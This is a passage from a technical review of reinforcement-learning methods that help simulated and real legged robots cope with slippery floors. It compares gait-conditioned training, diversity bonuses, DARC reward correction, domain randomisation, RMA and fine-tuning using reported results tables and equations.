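Quick steps can also use more energy. The table gives the simulated robot's mechanical power in watts at four speeds. The "gait-free" policy was trained without the eight settings or their reward terms.

| Gait | 0 m/s | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
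| Trot, 2 steps per second | 11 | 25 | 55 | 104 |
| Trot, 3 steps per second | 9 | 24 | 53 | 98 |
| Trot, 4 steps per second | 9 | 26 | 60 | 114 |
| Pace | 13 | 25 | 55 | 99 |
| Pronk | 32 | 43 | 68 | 112 |
| Bound | 22 | 39 | 78 | 127 |
| Gait-free | 17 | 35 | 64 | 102 |

At 3 metres per second, the trot with the quickest rhythm used about 16% more power than the one with the middle rhythm, although the results varied by nearly as much. A source reward with a strong energy penalty could therefore favour the slower rhythm and leave the robot without the gait for sprinting on slippery ground.

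The gait-free policy used more power than the middle trot at every speed, even though its reward also penalised torque. Ordinary training had produced a less efficient gait than the robot was capable of.

### Tests on unfamiliar ground

Margolis and Agrawal ran the same policies in simulation on ground with raised platforms up to 16 cm high, which none of the policies had been trained on. The scores are fractions of the maximum, averaged over three seeds.

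| Gait | Speed reward, flat | Speed reward, platforms | Time upright, platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Pace | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Pronk | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Bound | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Gait-free | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The gait-free policy matched the target speed best on flat ground. On the platforms, trotting and pacing kept the robot upright longer and pronking matched the target speed better, but the gains were small.

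A human pilot changed the real robot's settings to suit each obstacle. The robot climbed stairs and curbs with a high foot swing, pushed through thick bushes, and crawled under a bar 22 cm above the ground. With a wide stance, it stayed upright when someone shoved it. No single setting handled everything. The high-frequency gait it used to sprint on slippery ground failed when someone shoved its legs, and stairs needed a low frequency. These were demonstrations without success rates, so they don't show how reliably the robot can do these things.

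These results also don't isolate the effect of a broader reward. Friction varied from 0.4 to 1.0 during training, along with the robot's payload and motor strength. The policy also received the last 30 observations, or 0.6 seconds of movement, and an estimate of the floor's friction. The gait-free policy had the same advantages, but Margolis and Agrawal do not report how it did on slippery ground. Training both policies at one fixed friction level and then comparing them on a slick floor would be a cleaner test.

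Designers who write reward terms by hand must know in advance what the target task will require. Margolis and Agrawal partly avoid this problem. They only had to identify general ways in which gaits vary and include a wide enough range to be useful, without writing a reward for bushes or wet floors.

Even so, choosing the terms takes expertise. Rewarding a constant distance between the left and right feet would have penalised the robot for turning quickly, so Margolis and Agrawal used a rule that adjusts each foot's target position to the body's speed and rhythm. The gait settings also made the robot worse at moving fast while turning fast.

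### Rewarding variety without naming it

Kumar and colleagues avoid naming gaits altogether. Their method, Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning (SMERL), trains a network that takes a label $z$ as an extra input, so that each label produces a different policy. A second network, the discriminator, tries to identify the label from the states the robot visits. The reward at each step is

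$$r_{\text{SMERL}} = r + \alpha\, \mathbb{1}\big[R \ge R^{*} - \varepsilon\big]\,\big(\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct label, $p(z)$ is the probability of guessing it by chance, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The term in square brackets applies the bonus only when the return $R$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $R^{*}$, the best return an ordinary agent achieved beforehand. With five labels, the bonus is 0 when the discriminator does no better than chance and $\alpha \ln 5$, or about $1.6\alpha$, when it gives the correct label a probability of 1. A policy cannot earn the bonus by falling over in an unusual way, because its return would be too low.

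On a new task, the robot runs each policy for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return.

Kumar and colleagues define a "robustness set" of target tasks that this approach should handle. A target task belongs to the set if its best policy loses at most $\varepsilon$ on the source task and moves the robot in the same way on both tasks.

A slippery floor can meet these conditions. The gentler gait in the earlier friction example doesn't slip on either floor, so it moves the robot the same way on both. But if the best gait on the slippery floor involves sliding or recovering from slips, the same actions would move the robot differently on a dry floor, and the second condition fails.

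The margin $\varepsilon$ also has to be wide enough. In the earlier example, gait A earned 10 on the dry floor and the more careful gait B earned 7. SMERL would reward gait B for being different only if $\varepsilon$ were at least 3.

The proof also assumes enough labels to cover all near-optimal policies. Five labels cannot guarantee a careful policy, because the robot could earn the full bonus by walking at five different body heights with the same slippery footing.

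### Different policies for different disturbances

Kumar and colleagues trained HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper without disturbances, then tested them with an obstacle, a force on one joint or a temporary motor failure. Averaged over three seeds, SMERL was at least as robust as SAC, whether SAC used one policy or five. For Walker2d with failed motors, adding the diversity bonus regardless of return worked better than SMERL. None of the tests changed friction.

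The table gives the returns of SMERL's five HalfCheetah policies at several levels of force. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

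Policy 5 did best without a disturbance, so a method that kept only the best source policy would have chosen it. But policy 1 did best at a force of 300, and policy 3, the worst on the source task, did best at 500. Every policy did badly at 900. Policy 3 also did better at 500 than at 300, so some of these differences may be noise.

### Mixing weights instead of rewarding differences

*Learning a Subspace of Policies for Online Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (Gaya, Soulier and Denoyer, 2021) introduced a single-task method that trains two sets of weights together and uses a random mixture of them in each episode. This method later became Continual Subspace of Policies.

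A penalty keeps the two sets from becoming alike. Every mixture is trained on the ordinary task reward, with no bonus for behaving differently. On a changed task, the robot tries several mixtures and keeps the best.

Gaya and colleagues trained HalfCheetah and Ant at normal friction and tested them at 0.5 to 1.5 times that level. The table gives average returns over ten training runs. The last two methods had ten policies to choose from. The "diversity bonus" method resembles SMERL but always adds the bonus. Gaya and colleagues chose the size of its bonus using the test results, which gives this method an advantage.

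| Body | Friction | Single policy | Mixed weights | Diversity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | × 0.5 | 7,953 | 10,662 | 10,003 |
| HalfCheetah | × 0.75 | 8,652 | 11,434 | 10,637 |
| HalfCheetah | × 1.25 | 8,579 | 11,982 | 10,781 |
| HalfCheetah | × 1.5 | 6,999 | 11,659 | 10,335 |
| Ant | × 0.5 | 2,747 | 4,918 | 4,527 |
| Ant | × 0.75 | 6,755 | 7,693 | 7,823 |
| Ant | × 1.25 | 7,454 | 7,487 | 7,695 |
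| Ant | × 1.5 | 7,505 | 7,589 | 7,860 |

The Ant results at half friction are the most relevant to slipping. The mixed-weights method scored almost 80% more than a single policy, but about a third less than the 7,630 it earned at normal friction. At higher friction, a single policy did about as well as the best of ten mixtures.

Much of the gain can come from having several policies to choose from. Across all 16 altered versions of HalfCheetah, a single policy averaged 7,697. Choosing the best of five separately trained policies raised the average to 9,410, and choosing the best of five mixtures raised it to 10,413. Ordinary variation between training runs therefore accounted for almost two thirds of the improvement, but training five separate policies took five times as much experience.

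Mixing weights may also create differences that become clearer when the physics changes. In HalfCheetah, a classifier identified which of five mixtures was in control with 82% accuracy on the source task and 87% on the altered tasks.

Gaya and colleagues left SMERL out of the comparison because it needs the return of a whole episode, which makes it awkward to combine with PPO. In preliminary tests, SMERL had no advantage over a well-tuned diversity bonus.

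### When the useful gait scores badly in training

A diverse set of policies can still lack the one the target task needs. At half the normal gravity, no method in these experiments raised Ant's average return above 360, even with 20 policies to choose from.

At 1.5 times normal gravity, the best of ten mixtures scored 1,711. A small diversity bonus gave a score of 921, but a bonus ten times larger gave 4,564. The larger bonus lowered Ant's return on the source task by about 30%, from 7,739 to 5,388. The high-gravity scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2,033 for the larger bonus, but they suggest that the gait that worked there earned a much lower return on the source task than the best gait did. SMERL would not reward such a gait for being different unless its margin allowed returns that far below the best.

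Neither SMERL nor the mixed-weights experiments continued training on the target task. They show that one of several policies may already work on that task, but not that a diverse set gives fine-tuning a better starting point. If every policy slips, the robot still has to learn a new gait.

### Correcting the source reward for the target's physics

If some experience of the target task is available, it can guide source training directly. *Maintaining the illusion of reality* (Eysenbach, 2020) describes a car that learns to accelerate hard and cut corners on a dry racetrack, then skids on an icy road. The car could still practise on the dry track if it lost reward for manoeuvres that depend on the track's grip.

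Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) derive such a penalty in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Domain Adaptation with Rewards from Classifiers (DARC), applies when the source and target have the same reward but different dynamics.

The derivation starts with a trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions. Let $P^{\text{tgt}}_t$ be the probability that the target's dynamics produce the movement at step $t$, given the state and action there, and let $P^{\text{src}}_t$ be the same probability on the source. A desirable trajectory is one that earns a high reward and is likely under the target's dynamics:

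$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_1) \prod_t P^{\text{tgt}}_t\; \exp\Big(\sum_t r_t\Big)$$

Let $\pi_t$ be the probability that the robot's policy chooses the action at step $t$. When the robot practises on the source task, it produces trajectories with probability

$$q(\tau) = p(s_1) \prod_t P^{\text{src}}_t\, \pi_t$$

DARC makes $q$ as close as possible to $p$ by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log q(\tau) - \log p(\tau)$ over the robot's own trajectories. The starting-state terms cancel, which leaves

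$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\Vert\, p) = -\,\mathbb{E}_q \sum_t \big[\, r_t + \Delta r_t - \log \pi_t \,\big] + \text{constant}$$

$$\Delta r_t = \log \frac{P^{\text{tgt}}_t}{P^{\text{src}}_t}$$

Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the ordinary reward plus $\Delta r$, with an entropy bonus from the $-\log \pi_t$ term. The correction $\Delta r$ is negative when a movement is more likely on the source than on the target, and zero when it is equally likely on both.

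Suppose a foot that pushes hard grips 90% of the time on the dry floor and 10% on the wet one. During dry practice, the correction is ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.2, each time the foot grips and +2.2 each time it slips, for an average of −1.76. A gentler push that grips 95% of the time on the dry floor and 90% on the wet one has an average correction of only −0.02. If the original reward is 2 for the hard push and 1.5 for the gentle one, the corrected rewards average 0.24 and 1.48, so training on the dry floor now favours the gentle push even though the reward still contains no explicit penalty for slipping.

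### Estimating the correction

DARC does not need to know the two sets of transition probabilities. It trains two classifiers to tell source experience from target experience. One receives the state, the action and the next state, while the other receives only the state and the action. The correction is the difference between their log-odds:

$$\Delta r = \log\frac{P(\text{target} \mid s,a,s')}{P(\text{source} \mid s,a,s')} - \log\frac{P(\text{target} \mid s,a)}{P(\text{source} \mid s,a)}$$

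The second classifier matters because the robot may visit some states more often on one floor than on the other. Without it, the correction would penalise the robot for visiting states common in the source data, even if the physics there is the same on both floors. Removing this classifier made DARC considerably worse.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on a robot arm, HalfCheetah and Ant, each with one joint disabled in the target. A fourth task put a wall behind a HalfCheetah that could earn reward by running in either direction. In three of the four tasks, DARC matched or exceeded the final performance of training directly on the target, using a fifth to a tenth as much target experience. Fine-tuning did about as well as DARC on the arm and the HalfCheetah with a disabled joint, but poorly on Ant and the wall task. Each result comes from three seeds.

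Ordinary source training can encourage the wrong behaviour, as an experiment by Eysenbach and colleagues shows. They trained an arm without the correction for the first 100,000 steps, and $\Delta r$ steadily fell as the arm relied more on the joint that would not work in the target. After they switched the correction on, $\Delta r$ rose to about zero as the arm learned to move without depending on that joint.

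In another experiment, the Humanoid robot received no task reward. Source episodes always lasted 300 steps, while target episodes ended when the robot fell. With DARC, the robot learned to stay standing for almost the whole episode. DARC's correction alone can therefore teach a behaviour that the task reward does not encourage, provided that behaviour and its alternatives have different outcomes under the target's dynamics.

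### What the correction cannot teach

DARC assumes that every transition possible in the target is also possible in the source. If the robot's feet never slip on the source floor, the correction can discourage gaits that depend on too much grip, but it cannot teach the robot to recover from slips, because the robot never gets to practise. The wall task also broke this assumption, because the robot could hit the wall only in the target. DARC still worked there, but the robot only had to avoid the wall, not recover from hitting it.

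The source also needs enough randomness, because in a completely predictable simulator the ratio of probabilities can be zero or infinite. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest adding noise or combining several source environments. They found that DARC worked best when the source task had many possible solutions and only some of them failed in the target.

The guarantee also requires the target's best policy to do almost as well on the source. Under this assumption, DARC loses at most

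$$4 R_{\max} \sqrt{\varepsilon / 2}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, including the entropy bonus, and $\varepsilon$ here limits the total difference in dynamics over an episode. In the example above, even the gentle push adds about 0.017 to that total each time. After 100 pushes the total is 1.7, and the bound exceeds 3.6 times the largest possible return. The guarantee is therefore of little use for long walks.

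Transfer from a dry floor to a wet one often fits the assumption that the target task's best policy also works on the source task, since a gait that grips on the wet floor usually works on the dry one. Transfer from wet to dry may not fit it, because the fastest gait on a dry floor could cause a fall on a wet one.

*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests cases where this assumption is likely to fail. In some, the source robot had a disabled joint and the target robot was intact. In others, gravity or density differed between source and target. The paper's method, DARAIL, trains a second policy to reproduce the sequence of states that DARC reached on the source, using whatever actions the target requires.

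| Change | Body | DARC on source | DARC on target | DARAIL on target | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source joint disabled | HalfCheetah | 6,995 | 4,133 | 7,067 | 8,543 |
| Source joint disabled 80% of the time | Walker2d | 3,896 | 2,669 | 4,366 | 3,899 |
| Target gravity × 1.5 | HalfCheetah | 4,897 | 653 | 4,093 | 6,894 |
| Target gravity × 1.5 | Walker2d | 4,130 | 257 | 4,409 | 4,254 |
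| Target gravity × 0.5 | Ant | 348 | 2,058 | 990 | 3,380 |
| Target density × 1.5 | HalfCheetah | 9,380 | 8,833 | 11,515 | 6,309 |

DARC's return on Walker2d fell by 94% when the policy moved to the target at 1.5 times normal gravity. Its return on HalfCheetah fell by only 6% when density rose by half, so DARC can still work after a change of physics. Guo and colleagues label the last column "optimal", but DARC and DARAIL both beat it at higher density, so it is not an upper limit. DARAIL usually did better than DARC on the target, but worse with Ant at half gravity.

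When the joint was disabled in the target instead, DARC lost little performance in the transfer. In the source, the robot could practise moving without using the joint, which worked equally well on both bodies. This is closer to learning a gentle gait on a dry floor before moving to a wet one.

### The cost of target data

DARC needs experience from the target before source training finishes. Eysenbach and colleagues collected one target step for every ten source steps in most of their experiments. The robot doesn't need to observe the target's reward, but it may have to slip on the real floor before the classifiers can learn which movements to penalise.

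A robot that can practise on the target task can also fine-tune there, so DARC is worth its added complexity only if it uses that practice better than fine-tuning does. It did not clearly do so in two of the four original tasks. More target data may not fix a failure either. When the joint was disabled in the source task, Guo and colleagues increased DARC's target experience from 20,000 to 50,000 steps on the running bodies, but performance did not improve much.

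Later methods use the mismatch between source and target in other ways. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) describes one, VGDF, which discards source transitions whose estimated values disagree with those expected under the target's dynamics. *DADiff* (2026) compares adjusting the rewards of source data with selecting which data to keep. Adjusting rewards failed badly on a HalfCheetah without thighs and a Hopper with a large head, while selection worked on both. The selected data included more low-reward examples, which may have helped the policy learn what to avoid.

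How well these methods work also depends on how much the source and target dynamics differ. *Generative Support Realignment for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reusing source data directly helped more after small changes, such as altered gravity, than after large ones, such as a new body shape. *MOBODY* (2025) argues that filtering source data or adjusting its rewards does little to explore the target when the robot cannot collect new experience there, and proposes learning a model of the target's dynamics instead. On a wet floor, data from a dry floor is still accurate for steps where the foot would grip but wrong for steps where it would slip, so it is least useful for learning how to recover from a slip.

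## How varied friction in training changes what a simple reward teaches

DARC changes the source reward, but a designer can change the source floor instead. In domain randomisation, the simulator varies physical parameters, such as friction and mass, during training. If some floors are slippery, an ordinary speed reward can favour careful footing without any term for it. This is the best argument against the view that a reward must include a term for every behaviour the robot will need.

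### How variation breaks a tie

Suppose the simulator draws a friction coefficient $\mu$ from a distribution $p$ for each episode. Training then maximises the return averaged over floors:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim p}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; \pi, \mu\Big]\Big]$$

This has the same form as the average Ghosh and colleagues use, except that the designer chooses the distribution. Once training includes floors on which two tied policies differ, the better one usually earns a higher average reward.

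The sliding block, with its constant push $b$ and gain $k$, shows how this works. On a floor with drag $D$, its speed error is $(D - b)/k$. If it starts moving on every floor, the average squared error is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(D-b)^2\big]}{k^2} = \frac{\text{Var}(D) + (\bar D - b)^2}{k^2}$$

where $\bar D$ is the average drag. On a single floor the variance is zero, so setting $b$ to the drag removes the error at any positive gain.

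Now suppose half the episodes use a friction coefficient of 0.2 and half use 0.6. The average drag is 3.92 newtons and the variance is 3.85, so no value of $b$ removes the error on both floors. With $b$ at 3.92, a gain of 2 leaves a squared error of 0.96, while a gain of 20 leaves 0.0096. The same reward formula now strongly favours the higher gain, which keeps the error small on both floors.

Varying the friction in training can also outweigh a force penalty that favoured the fragile controller. With a penalty of $c = 0.1$, the best gain on the first floor alone was about 3.2. When training includes both floors, a low gain causes a speed error throughout the run, while a high gain uses extra force only at the start, so the best gain for a 50-second run rises to about 20.

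The friction range has to include floors where the behaviour matters. Varying friction between 0.6 and 1.5 would not discourage the harder-pushing gait from the earlier friction example, because that gait never slips in that range.

### Crouching without a reward for crouching

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, tested the same idea with obstacles. They trained simulated bodies on random courses containing hurdles, gaps, walls, ramps and low platforms. Each body had the same reward on every course. For a four-legged body, it was

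$$r = v + 0.05\,n_z - 0.01\,\lVert u\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is forward speed, $n_z$ runs from −1 when the torso is upside down to 1 when it is upright, and $u$ is the vector of torques. The body learned to jump over gaps and steer around walls, because those were the ways to keep moving forward.

A two-legged walker is an even clearer case. Its reward included a penalty for holding its torso above or below a height of 1.2 metres, so crouching by 0.4 metres reduced the reward by 0.4 per step. It still learned to crouch under the platforms on its course, because crouching let it keep moving forward, and moving forward at 1 metre per second added 10.

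Heess and colleagues also compared policies trained on flat ground with policies trained on hurdles. They tested both after changing the ground's friction, slope or surface, or the strength of the motors, and the policies' observations did not include these changes. Hurdle training gave a notable advantage in some cases. Neither group had practised on varied friction, so hurdle training may have taught general skills such as recovering from a stumble. The comparison used representative policies instead of averages over many training runs, so it is weak evidence about friction in particular.

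Obstacles are in one respect easier to adapt to than slippery floors, because these policies received measurements of the terrain ahead. The policies still had to clear some obstacles by chance before training could reinforce the right movement. The walker learned faster on courses whose hurdles grew gradually taller than on courses that mixed low and tall ones. Results for a humanoid varied widely between random seeds, and some runs seemed to get stuck with poor gaits. Heess and colleagues do not claim that varied environments are enough on their own.

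### One cautious gait or a gait for each floor

Varied friction can teach a robot to use one gait everywhere or to change gait with the floor. Take the two gaits from the earlier dry and wet floors, with a reward for speed alone. Gait A earns 10 on the dry floor and 5 on the wet one, while gait B earns 7 on both. If a fraction $p$ of training floors are wet, the average returns are

$$\text{always A: } 10 - 5p, \qquad \text{always B: } 7, \qquad \text{A on dry, B on wet: } 10 - 3p$$

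A policy that can't tell the floors apart should use gait A until wet floors make up 60% of training. Above that share, it should use gait B everywhere and score 3 points less on every dry floor. Adding a few wet floors may therefore leave the gait unchanged, while adding many may make the robot needlessly cautious on dry ones. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) describes this caution as a common result of domain randomisation when the dynamics vary widely.

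Whenever training includes both floors, a robot that switches gaits to suit the floor earns more reward than one that always uses the same gait, as long as it loses little reward while identifying the floor. To switch, the robot has to infer the friction from its recent movement.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021; a different team from the one behind SMERL) shows how to train a policy that does this. Its method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, trains a four-legged A1 robot entirely in simulation, in two stages.

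In the first stage, the policy receives information that a real robot wouldn't have. The simulator supplies a vector $e$ of 17 numbers: the friction coefficient, 12 motor strengths, the height of the terrain, and three numbers for mass and its position. An encoder compresses these into eight numbers, $z$. The policy then chooses an action from $z$, the robot's current state $x$ and its previous action:

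$$z_t = \text{enc}(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t,\, a_{t-1},\, z_t)$$

PPO trains the encoder and the policy together, which encourages $z$ to keep whatever helps the policy choose actions.

The second stage trains a network called the adaptation module to estimate $z$ from the last 50 states and actions, or half a second of movement. This is possible because the same command moves a leg differently when the foot has less grip. The correct $z$ is available in simulation, so training can minimise the squared error $\lVert \hat z - z\rVert^2$.

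The robot collects this training data while walking with the module's own estimates, which are poor at first, so the data includes stumbles as well as smooth walking. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second while the policy acts 100 times a second.

Kumar and colleagues compared several versions in simulation, with three training runs per version and 1,000 test episodes per run:

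| Version | Information about the physics | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | the true encoding | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | an encoding estimated from recent movement | 73.5% |
| Robust policy | none | 62.4% |
| System identification | estimates of the 17 original numbers | 56.5% |
| Adaptation module removed | no updated encoding | 52.1% |
| Advantage-weighted regression | an encoding fitted through practice in the test environment | 41.7% |

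The robust policy is the best baseline for judging the value of inference, because it learned to walk without an encoding. Rapid Motor Adaptation beat it by 11 percentage points. Removing the adaptation module caused a larger drop, but that policy had learned to rely on information it no longer received.

Estimating the encoding also worked better than estimating the original parameters. Different combinations of parameters can have the same effect on movement, so recent movement may not reveal which combination is present, but the policy only needs enough information to choose a response. The last method in the table was at a disadvantage because it adapts slowly and the physics changed about once every 100 steps.

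These tests went only slightly beyond the training conditions in most respects. Friction ranged from 0.05 to 4.5 in training and from 0.04 to 6.0 in testing.

Kumar and colleagues tested the real robot on an oil-covered plastic sheet, with its feet wrapped in plastic. It crossed in 90% of runs. In one recorded crossing, parts of the estimated encoding changed when the feet began to slip. The robot then recovered roughly its original rhythm with slightly higher torques, and the encoding stayed at its new level while the floor was slippery. This is good evidence that the policy adapts to slipping. But they did not test the robust policy on the real robot, so we can't tell how much inference helped on oil.

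It also does not show that varied friction is enough without a slip penalty. The reward deducts 0.8 times the squared speed of each foot in contact with the ground. A foot sliding at 0.35 metres per second reduces the reward by about 0.1 per step, while walking forward at that speed adds 7. The penalty is small, but training without it would be a cleaner test of the speed reward.

### Choosing the range in advance

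The designer has to choose a range of friction before knowing exactly where the robot will walk. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works, find that people still choose such ranges largely by trial and error. Theory offers limited help. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that the known bounds on performance after domain randomisation assume a finite set of actions or similar restrictions, while most robots have continuous actions.

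A randomisation range can be too narrow or too wide. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) compares three sets of ranges for a humanoid. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow set, 0.20 with the middle set and 0.27 with the wide set. Errors in sideways speed and turning barely changed. The middle set was tuned on that robot, so it may not work on others.

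Variation doesn't always reduce performance. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), policies trained with and without domain randomisation performed about equally well in simulation, and those trained without it were slightly slower on average. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the robot's important properties first and varying only what remains uncertain.

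The way a simulator samples friction matters too. Simulators often use one friction coefficient for a foot at rest and a lower one for a sliding foot. The bicycle project's default method drew both independently from 0.5 to 1.2, then lowered the sliding coefficient to match the resting one whenever it was higher. With uniform draws, this makes the two equal in half of samples. The project instead drew the sliding coefficient first, then drew the resting one from the values above it.

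A wide range of friction is also easier to learn if training widens it gradually. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) multiplies every range by a factor that starts at 0. The factor rises by 0.01 after an episode in which the robot stays up and keeps its average speed error below 0.4 metres per second, and falls by 0.01 otherwise. At full width, the static friction coefficient ranges from 0.05 to 2.0. Kumar and colleagues also widened their ranges during training.

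### When good floors hide bad ones

Averaging reward over surfaces with different friction can remove one tie between behaviours that earn equal reward but create another. Dimmig and Kobilarov (2024) found this in *Non-Prehensile Aerial Manipulation using Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated drone that pushes a small cube across a table. They trained it in 32 environments at once, each with a different friction coefficient between the cube and the table. The reward depended on the drone's position and tilt and the cube's progress towards a goal, but not on friction.

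Some policies became reliable at a few friction levels, while others performed adequately at all of them, and the two kinds earned the same total reward. For example, a policy that completes four goals in each of 16 environments and none in the other 16 completes 64 goals, the same as a policy that completes two in each of the 32. Rewarding the average return therefore doesn't favour the second policy, although it is much safer when the friction is unknown. Dimmig and Kobilarov expect longer training to favour a policy that does well everywhere, but they did not show this.

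One remedy is to maximise the average return in the worst cases. In the example, the first policy averages no goals in its worst 16 environments and the second averages two, so they no longer tie. He and Xu describe several such methods, and judge that they are useful when the target is unknown and failure would have serious consequences, but otherwise lower performance needlessly.

The choice of friction levels also affected the drone. Dimmig and Kobilarov trained on coefficients from 0.05 to 0.3 and from 0.55 to 0.8, then tested from 0.2 to 0.6. They found that concentrating training on the two ends made the policy more robust across the whole range. Adding the slipperiest level also helped, perhaps because a cube that slides further produces more varied rewards early in training.

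The drone still found a shortcut when friction varied. When the goals alternated between the two ends of the table, it learned to circle the table and keep pushing to the right, whether or not the cube was moving. With random goals, it completed about a tenth as many goals as it did with alternating ones.

### Fine-tuning after broad source training

Broad source training could help fine-tuning because the policy may already have the behaviour the target task needs, or may show it often enough for further training to reinforce it. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman et al., 2024) tested fine-tuning after training on a very wide range of two-dimensional physics puzzles. The random levels combine shapes, joints, motors and thrusters in different ways.

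The reward is the same in every level. The agent earns 1 if a green shape touches a blue one and loses 1 if the green shape touches a red one. It also earns a smaller reward for bringing the green and blue shapes closer together. None of these terms directly rewards walking, balancing or jumping.

Many random levels are trivial or impossible, so the training method looks for levels with a high value of

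$$\text{learnability} = q(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the agent's success rate on the level. Levels that the agent always or never solves score 0, and one it solves half the time scores 0.25. A similar rule could choose friction levels on which a robot sometimes falls, without a designer picking them by hand.

Matthews and colleagues trained the agent for 5 billion steps on random levels, then fine-tuned it separately on each large hand-designed level and compared it with agents trained there from scratch. Fine-tuning usually did better. On hard versions of Hopper and Walker, the fine-tuned agents completed the level competently, while agents trained from scratch could not do so consistently. The pretrained agent had not solved either level before fine-tuning, so pretraining helped even where zero-shot performance was low. On one level, where the agent had to steer a thruster around large obstacles,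 fine-tuning was slower than training from scratch.

In another level, a car has to move away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. Agents trained from scratch for a billion steps never reached the goal. The pretrained agent reached it about 5% of the time without having trained on the level. Those rare successes gave fine-tuning something to reinforce, and a little of it made the agent reach the goal reliably. Matthews and colleagues stress that pretraining made this kind of difference on only 2 of their 74 hand-designed levels.

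These experiments are good evidence that broad source training can help fine-tuning. They don't show how much of the benefit came from breadth, because they didn't include an agent pretrained on a narrow set of levels and then fine-tuned in the same way. The pretrained agent also had 5 billion extra steps of experience. The agent observes each shape's friction directly, so it never has to infer how slippery a surface is.

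### Humanoids that learned on flat ground first

Fine-tuning can also work when the pretraining data comes only from flat ground. In *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Radosavovic, Kamat and colleagues (2024) first trained a network to predict recorded movements, without a reward. They then fine-tuned it with PPO on slopes, obstacles and rough ground, with friction between 0.3 and 2 times its default value.

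Fine-tuning for 100 million steps gave considerably better results than training from scratch, even with 200 million steps, on uneven ground, under external pushes and in following speed commands. Both policies had the same rewards and terrains, and the researchers tuned the from-scratch settings separately. The policy trained from scratch had a lopsided gait and dragged its left leg.

On slippery ground, fine-tuning substantially improved the pretrained policy's success rate. This shows that fine-tuning added useful skill, but the slip test didn't include a policy trained from scratch, so it doesn't show that pretraining made that skill easier to learn.

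The source was also more varied than its flat ground suggests, because much of the recorded movement came from an earlier policy trained with varied physics. The fine-tuning reward also discouraged slipping indirectly, by penalising the force on each foot multiplied by the foot's velocity. If the 45-kilogram robot slid on one foot at 0.5 metres per second with a friction coefficient of 0.4, that term would subtract about 0.18 per step, compared with a maximum reward of 1 for following the commanded forward and sideways speed.

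*Toward Robust, Contact-Aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (Gu, 2026) describes a test in which the reward had no slip term. A network first imitated a hand-designed walking controller for the same model of humanoid, Digit. PPO then fine-tuned it on varied terrain with randomised dynamics. The reward covered forward and turning speed, torque and rocking of the body.

Gu added a penalty for departing from the old controller, with a weight of

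$$w = 5\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\dot z^2}{0.0159}\right)$$

where $\dot z$ is the body's vertical speed in metres per second. The old controller assumes that the body stays at a constant height, so its advice is less reliable when $\dot z$ is large. The weight is 5 when the body moves level and about 0.4 when it rises or falls at 0.2 metres per second.

The real robot then had to step onto a board covered in poppy seeds or olive oil:

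| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Hand-designed controller | 0% |
| Training from scratch | 0% |
| Fine-tuning without the penalty | 40% |
| Fine-tuning with a constant penalty | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with Gu's varying penalty | 100% |

Fine-tuning therefore produced a policy that could recover from slips without being rewarded for it, even though the controller it had imitated assumed that feet never slip. The constant penalty kept the policy too close to that controller. But the 100% comes from only five attempts. If the 40% also comes from five, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The policy trained from scratch also transferred badly to a second simulator, so its failure on the board may have had little to do with friction. Gu didn't compare different amounts of randomisation, so it is unclear how much the varied dynamics contributed.

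*Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) follows the same order, pretraining in an unchanging environment and then fine-tuning with friction coefficients from 0 to 2. In all three cases, much of the variety came during fine-tuning, so they don't test whether varying the friction of the source floors would have made fine-tuning on a single slick floor easier.

### When the target lies outside the range

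Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation in *Beyond Domain Randomization*. They pretrained a two-legged robot's policy with varied physics, then adapted it to specific conditions that could lie outside the training range, including an oiled floor and a payload weighing 80% as much as the robot.

During pretraining, they also trained a dynamics model to predict the robot's next state. They collected a limited amount of movement data from the real robot under the new conditions and used it to update the model. PPO then fine-tuned the policy entirely inside the updated model.

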